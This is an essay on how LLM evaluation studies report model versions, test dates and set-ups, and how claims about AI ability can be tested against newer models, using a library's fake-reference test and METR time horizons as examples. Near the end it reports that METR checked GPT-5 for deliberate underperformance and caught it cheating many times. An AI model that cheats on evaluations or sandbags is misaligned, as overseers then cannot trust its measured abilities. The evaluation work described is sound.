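The share of papers that state every applicable detail rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026, but none of the 705 education papers did. Reporting of test dates did not clearly improve over time. About 28% of medical papers gave a test date, compared with 5% of coding papers. Medical papers made up a larger share of the readable texts than of the whole collection, so the share of all papers that give a test date is probably below 18.4%.

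Some of these omissions are less serious than they look. A researcher who used an API and doesn't mention tools probably didn't provide any. If the researcher used a chatbot, the same omission is harder to interpret, because the product may have searched the web.

Papers in leading medical journals do better on some details. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 such papers, of which 96.9% gave the model's version and 50.9% gave the date of the queries. Only 15.1% explained how they handled randomness, and 6.3% stated whether the model had web access. "Version" in these papers may often mean a name like GPT-4 rather than a snapshot. Iacono's July 2026 audit found that only seven of 40 publications identified the model as precisely as a dated snapshot does.

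### Three checklists compared

VERSIO-AI, Gringras and Salahshoor's proposed checklist, covers any study that tests an existing model on a practical task. MI-CLEAR-LLM, by Park and colleagues, covers studies of accuracy in healthcare and has eight categories of items. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is much broader, with 19 main items and 50 subitems that cover medical research papers from the title to the sources of funding. The table shows how far the two medical checklists cover each of VERSIO-AI's 13 items.

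| VERSIO-AI item | MI-CLEAR-LLM | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact model version | Yes | Name and version |
| 2. Provider and access method | Yes, with the reason for choosing it | In part |
| 3. Test dates | Yes, for proprietary models | Yes, for closed models |
| 4. Tier, and why the researchers chose it | No | No |
| 5. Whether the claim is about the frontier, models in use or one tier | No | No |
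| 6. What the model was compared with | No | Yes |
| 7. Reasoning on or off | No | Not by name |
| 8. Amount of reasoning | No | Not by name |
| 9. Tools and retrieval of documents | In part | Not by name |
| 10. Harness and structure of the conversation | In part | Not by name |
| 11. Prompting strategy | Yes, with the full text of typical prompts | Yes |
| 12. Sampling settings and number of runs | Yes, with the method of combining answers | Settings only |
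| 13. Whether the conclusion matches the evidence | No | In part |

TRIPOD-LLM already covers, at least in part, four of the seven details that Gringras and Salahshoor describe as outside its scope: the model version, the test date, the prompts and the sampling settings. It does not name the other three (reasoning, tools and the harness), which have become more important since it came out in January 2025. Gallifant and colleagues planned for such changes by having a panel review the guideline every three months.

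Item 5 is the least familiar of the 13. A paper that tested GPT-5.4 mini would pass it if the paper was presented as a test of a model in everyday use, but not if it presented the result as a limit of frontier AI.

The medical checklists also include the date when the model's training ended, which VERSIO-AI does not list. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) show why this matters. GPT-4 scored perfectly on coding problems published before 5 September 2021 and zero on later ones, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier answers. MI-CLEAR-LLM also requires researchers to disclose any known overlap between their test questions and the training data.

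Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it fails item 1, 5 or 7. Their companion document lists items 1 and 3 instead, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. To help resolve disputes about model versions, studies should have to report the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor's estimate of how far papers trail the frontier varies almost fourfold depending on the test date they assume, and authors can state the actual date in a few words.

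### Changes behind the same name

Even a careful record can miss a change that the company has not announced. The best-known example is the 2023 dispute over GPT-4's falling score on prime numbers, which began with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that only the model's response to certain prompts had changed. Even if they were right, anyone who relied on those prompts still had a problem. If a study records only "GPT-4" and a score, later readers cannot tell a change in behaviour from a loss of ability.

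A developer, NinjaHawk, has since tried to measure such changes day by day. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes LiveNerf, a project to find out whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 deteriorated after its release. The project began about two and a half days after the launch. NinjaHawk first asked the model 2,336 questions in science, mathematics and other subjects, four times each. The model got about 97% of them either right every time or wrong every time, which made them useless for detecting small changes. From the rest, NinjaHawk built a fixed set of 78 questions and ran it daily with the same prompts, grading and version of Claude Code.

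The model scored 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. Neither change met the threshold NinjaHawk had set in advance. However, the method could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 percentage points or more, roughly five of the 78 questions, so it could have missed a smaller decline.

NinjaHawk weakened the model to check the method. Lowering the reasoning setting from high to medium reduced accuracy by 4.2 points, with a standard error of 3.9, so the drop could easily have been chance. Output length fell by 26%, which was much easier to detect. Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 also produced no reliable difference in accuracy, but output was about 23% shorter. Researchers could therefore record a model's typical output length along with its scores, with very little extra work. A sudden change in length would be a good reason to investigate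 whether the company had altered the model, though it would not be proof.

NinjaHawk reviewed 80 of the questions and found that eight seemed to have the wrong answer in the key and about 30 were ambiguous. A set of questions that a model sometimes gets wrong will naturally include some that are hard to grade. NinjaHawk disclosed these problems but kept the set unchanged, because replacing questions midway would have meant that later scores couldn't be compared with earlier ones.

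Companies sometimes disclose that a request sent to one model may be answered by another. Iacono notes that when a request to Claude Fable 5 triggered Anthropic's safeguards, the company could pass it to Opus 4.8. A study whose questions triggered those safeguards might report a mixture of both models' answers, so Iacono recommends recording refusals and substitutions wherever researchers can see them.

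### After a model is retired

Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the original test. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that continuous updates can prevent even the original researchers from reproducing a result. This is right about retired models and chatbots whose underlying model changes, but too strong for a dated snapshot that is still on sale. Mossel is criticising claims that AI has made scientific discoveries, so the problem affects reports of success as well as failure.

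Mossel proposes requiring the model's training code, searchable training data, weights (the numbers that training produces) and full transcripts. For most commercial models, researchers can supply only the transcripts. These are still valuable because a reader who doubts the grading can regrade the answers without access to the model. But they can't show what the model would have done with a better prompt.

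Models with downloadable weights largely avoid this problem. Park and colleagues advise researchers to record the exact release and where the weights came from, and to share a working copy if they can. However, a defender may object that a stronger closed model was available. Testing one model of each kind would give later researchers both a fixed point of comparison and a result for the stronger model.

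### The age of a model and the currency of a claim

A complete record shows how old the model is, but not whether the conclusion still holds, which Iacono calls the claim's currency. A general claim such as "language models score 68%" needs new evidence when better models come out, even if the paper is only a week old.

Iacono proposes six practices for authors:

1. Decide what kind of claim the paper makes: a dated observation, a statement about current ability, a description of how a product behaves, or a finding about people or institutions.
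2. Record the model and its set-up in full.
3. When a journal accepts the paper, add a dated note about newer releases and the conclusions they might affect.
4. If an important claim is likely to change, choose in advance a small set of cases to try on a successor.
5. Keep the original analysis and publish any update as a separate, dated version.
6. Name an event that would prompt a review, such as the retirement of the tested model, and put dates in the wording of the results.

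The third practice probably offers the most benefit for the effort, since it takes a few minutes, requires no new tests, and answers the old-model objection before anyone raises it. The fourth needs more care. Iacono suggests including difficult cases and important failures, but a set of only the old model's failures would make almost any successor look better, as Davis found with Marcus's questions. Nobody has yet shown that a small set predicts the result of a full rerun, and Iacono presents the framework as an untested proposal.

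Iacono also applied the framework to the audit itself, which GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had helped produce in two days through ChatGPT. In the resulting statement, Iacono acknowledges that the exact model behind the product, its settings and its cost are unknown. Iacono also explains that a Gemini model released after the data were final changes none of the audit's figures, so a note about newer models can give a reason to keep a conclusion unchanged.

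### Rewriting "AI fails at clinical diagnosis"

Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini with one plain prompt and no tools, and is reported to the public as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". In *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues offer policymakers three questions for such cases: what is the claim, what did the researchers test, and do the two match? They are mainly concerned with companies that overstate successes, but the questions apply equally well to failures.

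None of the headline's main words matches the study. "AI" was one small model from 2024. "Fails" has no meaning without a standard, such as how well doctors do on the same cases. "Clinical diagnosis" includes questioning and examining a patient, whereas in many studies the model gets a written summary with the relevant facts already in it. With invented results, an accurate version might be:

> In March 2026, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, a small model without a reasoning mode, attempted 200 written cases with one plain prompt and no tools. It put the right diagnosis first in 52% of attempts, compared with 71% for 12 doctors. This result does not extend to larger models, reasoning models or conversations with patients.

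The methods section would add the full prompt, the sampling settings, the number of attempts per case and the reason for choosing this model. If the reason was that a local clinic's symptom checker runs on it, the clinic has strong reason to reconsider the product. A defender may be right that a flagship model would have done better, but that doesn't help the clinic's patients unless the clinic switches. The study provides very little evidence about whether any AI can diagnose illness, and the sentence makes that clear.

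### Is it worth the effort?

Medical researchers already have many checklists to choose from. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* presents a 24-item checklist for studies of medical summaries and compares it with six others, which don't include VERSIO-AI or MI-CLEAR-LLM. A new checklist can also go unused. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review that applied the TRIPOD-LLM guideline to research on kidney medicine, found that studies often left out details of the model's set-up and prompts, though some of the studies may predate the guideline.

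The burden is a good reason to add the missing items to existing checklists, as Gringras and Salahshoor would prefer, rather than make authors complete several. It hardly justifies leaving the details out, because Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their three essential items take about 500 characters, and the rewritten sentence above is shorter than that. Researchers who run their tests from a script can publish the script, which already contains the exact model name, settings and prompts. Recording these details later is much harder, because after two years nobody may be able to work out which snapshot a chatbot was using.

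A full record of the model and set-up can show that an objection is wrong. If the researchers used the best model on sale the week of the test, at its highest reasoning setting and with suitable tools, anyone using the "wrong model" defence can no longer blame a cheap model or a careless set-up, and has to argue that a later release would do better. Critics of checklists are right that documentation does not make a test of a 2024 model current, and Gringras and Salahshoor do not claim that better reporting would narrow the gap between tested models and the frontier.

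## How can a claim be tested so that the next release does not dissolve it?

Researchers can decide in advance what a newer model would have to do to overturn their conclusion. Suppose a university library is deciding whether to warn students that chatbots invent references. Queen and Zou found that some recent models rarely do this, but others still do. The library needs a finding about the models its students use now, and needs to know how long it can keep repeating that finding.

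### Deciding what would count

The library should first specify what its claim covers. "Chatbots invent references" has no date and covers every product. A testable version is that, on 1 December 2026, six named models without web search each invent at least 5% of the references in the literature reviews they write. The six are the largest and the cheapest public models from three companies, and the claim can be true of some and false of others. The library also has to define an invented reference, for example as one that a librarian can't find in any of three named databases. Someone who objects that a model does better with web search may well be right, but that is a claim about a different set-up and needs its own test.

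The library must choose the 5% threshold before it sees any results, and the threshold should reflect what students do with the references. If 5% of references are fake and the fakes fall at random, a list of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). At 1%, the chance is 18%. Anyone who sets the threshold afterwards can pick one that gives the result they want. For example, a model that invents 10% of its references would fail the library's test but pass under Queen and Zou's threshold of 11%, which is a fifth of the 2023 rate.

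A test can set numerical thresholds even for matters of judgement. *AI and Its Consequences*, a set of dated forecasts, includes one on whether AI will be able to enforce the touch-move rule in chess, which requires players to move a piece they have touched. To pass, a system must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and justify its decision reasonably in more than 90% of ambiguous cases. The forecast gives this a 40% chance.

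The library should also test the six models' predecessors, for a total of 12 models, to check that the test has not become easier. Testing both tiers shows whether students could avoid the problem by paying. If only the large models pass, students on free plans still need the warning.

The library should keep some of the prompts private, because developers can train their models on anything it publishes. It could publish half and hide the rest. If a new model then invents two references on the published half and 18 on the hidden half, the library has good reason to suspect that the model was trained on the published prompts. But it can't test a closed model without sending the hidden prompts to the company's servers, so it should replace some of them in every round and run an older model on the replacements to check that they are equally hard.

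Keeping a test secret protects against memorised answers, but developers can still train on similar tasks. In a January note on the limits of its own tests, METR (2026) pointed out that companies can turn any task a computer can grade into training material. A critic writing at Transformer says that the leading companies are aggressively tuning their models for benchmarks like METR's. Such tuning is a problem only if the improvement doesn't carry over to ordinary use. For example, a developer who trains a model never to cite a work it can't identify has fixed the library's problem, whatever the motive.

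Finally, the library names the event that will trigger a rerun and the date on which the claim lapses without one. A manageable trigger is one of the three companies replacing its largest or cheapest model, with at most one rerun every three months. Rerunning after every release would be too much work, since a single company may have several in a month. The library could instead wait for a rise of several points on a public index such as Epoch AI's. A year is a reasonable time before the claim lapses, since most of the findings that Queen and Zou retested had faded or weakened substantially within 15 months. After 1 December 2027, the library should present the claim only as a record of what the models did in 2026.

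### What 300 references can settle

The library asks each model for 300 literature reviews on different topics and checks one randomly chosen reference from each. Suppose that a model invents 30 of them, a rate (p) of 0.1. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With 300 references (n) and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is about 7% to 14%. If the model invents none, its true rate may still be above zero. The upper bound (u) is the rate at which a sample of 300 would contain no fakes only 5% of the time:

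(1 − u)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so u ≈ 1%

The library decides in advance that its claim holds for a model if the whole interval lies above 5%, and fails if the whole interval lies below. This translates into counts that anyone can apply:

| Invented references (of 300) | Verdict on "at least 5%" | What the library does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | False of this model | Drops the warning for it |
| 8 to 22 | Undecided | Says so, and checks a further sample |
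| 23 or more | True of this model | Warns students |

The model with 30 fake references gets a warning and the model with none does not. A model with 12 has an interval of about 2% to 7%, so its result supports neither the critic nor the defender. The library should fix the size of any further sample beforehand, since someone who keeps adding references until the result looks right will be wrong more often than the 5% expected with 95% intervals. A borderline verdict on one model deserves little weight, because with 12 independent tests there is a 46% chance that at least one interval misses the true rate (1 − 0.95¹²).

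Checking ten references from each of 30 reviews would take less work, but a model that invents one reference in a review is more likely to invent others in the same review. If the correlation between references in the same review is 0.2, the 300 references give about as much information as 107 independent ones (300/2.8), and the interval for a 10% rate widens to about 6% to 17%.

Results also vary when nothing seems to have changed. Vilhuber (2026) explains in *Randomness in large language models* that a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, because of rounding, unannounced updates or the way some models route requests internally. He recommends treating outputs as draws from a distribution. If a model invents 30 references this year and its successor invents 24 next year, the difference is well within what chance would produce.

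### What the defender owes

Someone who says that the library's result does not count because a better model or set-up would have passed is making a prediction, and so takes on some responsibility for testing it. Just asking to see newer results carries no such responsibility, because it predicts nothing.

The defender should name the model, the set-up and the cost, for example the largest model from one of the companies, with web search and high reasoning, at no more than 20 cents a review. The cost matters because a student won't pay for a hundred attempts and a second model to check them. The defender should also predict a score. Under the library's rule, "seven or fewer" is a natural choice, and a less confident defender can add a probability.

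The defender should then run the test or pay for it. Testing one model is manageable, since checking 300 references by hand at three minutes each takes 15 hours. All 12 models would take 180 hours, or 18 if software can match nine in ten references to a database entry. AI can also do some of the rerunning. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied an AI workflow to the data and code behind 4,452 published economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. Somebody still has to judge which discrepancies matter, and the workflow had the original data. A study that needs patients or programmers is more expensive to rerun, so the defender may have to settle for paying part of the cost.

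Critics and defenders seldom have equal access to models. An academic may be unable to afford the top tier, while a company's employees may use it without limit. When the defender works for the developer, the developer should provide access and leave the prompts, grading and publication to someone else. METR discloses that several AI companies have given it access and free usage for its evaluations. Such help can compromise an evaluator that depends on it, but without it fewer people could test expensive models.

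Finally, both sides should accept the result and report it wherever the objection appeared. If the model invents 25 references, the defender should tell the same readers who heard that the study was out of date, and if it invents four, the library should tell its students. If nobody runs the test, the objection remains a prediction, and the library's finding keeps its original scope and expiry date.

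### Claims about trends

A critic or defender can also make a claim about the rate at which models change. New releases don't make a claim like this obsolete, because each one adds a data point. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR first establishes how long skilled people take over each task, mostly in software and research. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve:

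chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A horizon of five hours therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. It says nothing about how long the model itself works. Plotting the horizons of successive models against their release dates gives a doubling time, D. If the trend continues, the horizon d days from now will be

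h(d) = h(0) × 2^(d/D)

If the best model now has a horizon of five hours and the horizon doubles every 200 days, the best model should reach 20 hours in 400 days. If the best model at that point reaches only eight hours, that is evidence against the claim, and replying that someone tested the wrong model would be a weak defence.

Individual horizons are very uncertain. METR's January note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its author, one of the main researchers on the original paper, had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and regarded the slope of the long-run trend as much more important. An error in one horizon changes the slope little because the horizons span several orders of magnitude. If they double ten times in 2,000 days, the doubling time is 200 days. If the last horizon is twice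 what it should be, there were nine doublings, and the doubling time is 222 days.

A November 2026 check supports this. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the doubling time.

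Errors that grow with task length can change the slope of the trend. If METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, that could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. A modelling mistake had a similarly uneven effect. When METR (2026) corrected it in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

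Projecting the trend forward is riskier. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to METR's data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. Multiplying task length by the same factor is also not always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units that always mean the same amount of improvement. This objection counts more against claims such as "progress is accelerating" than against "the horizon on these tasks will double within seven months", which is about the measurement itself.

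A claim about a trend needs a scope, like any other claim. According to METR's January note, horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with success rates on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. So the horizon may be rising on METR's tasks even if AI cannot take over office projects of that length.

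The tests also have to keep up with the models. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. By November it was adding still longer tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update also included open-ended work, and METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Limited capacity may also delay METR's measurements or make it skip some releases, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

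Forecasters who commit to numbers can find out that they were wrong. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. He revised his views when this did not happen. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, erred in the other direction. On 14 January 2026 she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Within weeks of her forecast, Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it was much too low. The February estimate was still below her forecast, but with a doubling every four months it would become about 68 hours by December.

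The library could test the next-model form of the defence in the same way. If the largest models invented 40% of references in one year, 20% in the next and 10% in the third, a defender might predict 5% for the fourth. A result of 9% would count against the prediction. But students choosing a chatbot this week need the current figure rather than the trend.

### How bets have worked

A bet forces both sides to agree on terms. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that within three years AI would be able to draw what a complicated prompt described. The best image models then included the right objects but mixed them up, for instance by putting lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most of this. Vitor thought solving it would take something close to general intelligence.

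*Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander's account, gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would get five prompts and produce ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". If he and his opponent disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge. The bet could not go out of date, because Alexander would choose the best model at the time and either man could ask someone with access to run it.

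After three months, Alexander announced that he had won because he thought Google's Imagen had got three of the prompts right. His readers disagreed. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his team grade the images, and they accepted only one, a cat in a top hat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim. In January 2024 Chen's company gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. At the end of that year Alexander thought a newer version of Imagen had reached three, but he could not reach Chen, so he waited. On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT's GPT-4o got all five right at the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

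The dispute arose because "correct in every particular" was open to interpretation and someone with money at stake graded the pictures first. Outside graders and a fixed final date solved these problems. The standard was also generous, since a model that draws a scene correctly only one time in five has an 89% chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The five prompts had also been on a popular blog for three years, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Alexander tried a new prompt, about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven, and GPT-4o did not get it quite right. That prompt was harder than the originals, so the failure doesn't show whether GPT-4o had been trained on any of them.

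The bet settled what image models could do by 2025, but not whether they understand anything, the question that started the argument.

In December 2024, Marcus made a larger bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they listed ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Three of the tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Brundage can't win unless AI manages at least one of these three, because there are only seven others.

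In purely financial terms, odds of ten to one make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% confident of winning (20,000/22,000). In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. But both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the result decides only who picks the charity.

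The terms deal with several familiar excuses. Ten separate systems, each built for one task, would not count. Costs must stay modest, with a suggested limit of a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A task doesn't count as failed merely because no company saw a reason to attempt it. The two men have since clarified some terms. The mathematics task originally required translating "arbitrary" proofs into a form that a computer can check, but no finite test could show that a system can do this. It now requires success on 20 papers out of 20. They have not clarified "Oscar-calibre", and the judges, whom both sides must approve, will have broad discretion over it.

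### Designing the test together

Marcus and Brundage wrote their terms jointly and agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. In a fuller version of this, which researchers call an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together, state beforehand which results would change their minds, and publish the outcome under both names.

In the library's case, the critic could choose the topics, because a defender might pick well-known ones that models rarely get wrong. The defender could write the prompt and choose the settings within an agreed budget, and so could not later complain of poor elicitation. A neutral librarian would run the models and check the references. The critic might predict at least 23 fake references and the defender no more than seven. If the count were 15, they would jointly report that both predictions were wrong.

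Collaborations like this take time, and companies may release new models during the months the opponents spend agreeing on a design. The opponents can instead agree on a rule for choosing the model, as in Alexander's bet, such as using each company's best public model on the morning of the test. If no opponent is willing to take part, a critic can at least publish the design and invite objections before running the test.

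### Models that outsiders cannot test

A defender may say that a company already has a better, unreleased model, and this could well be true. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said that staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do so, the gap between what the public can test and what exists could become permanent.

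Outsiders can check some of what unreleased models produce. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can examine the proof without access to the model. A model's average performance is harder to check, because if a company published 300 flawless references from an internal model, nobody outside could tell how many others it had discarded.

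Independent evaluators can help if a company gives them access. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes tests of GPT-5 before its release, for which OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to show whether the results could be misleading. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and caught it cheating many times. The company can still withhold evidence from readers, however. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators a high level of access and let them publish their main conclusions, but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

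How much an unreleased model matters depends on the scope of the claim. Marcus and Brundage ask whether AI systems "exist" that can do the tasks, so their judges may have to consider models that the public can't use. The library's claim names six public models, so an internal model, which students can't use to write their literature reviews, has no bearing on it. If a company later replaces one of the six with that model, the change triggers a rerun.
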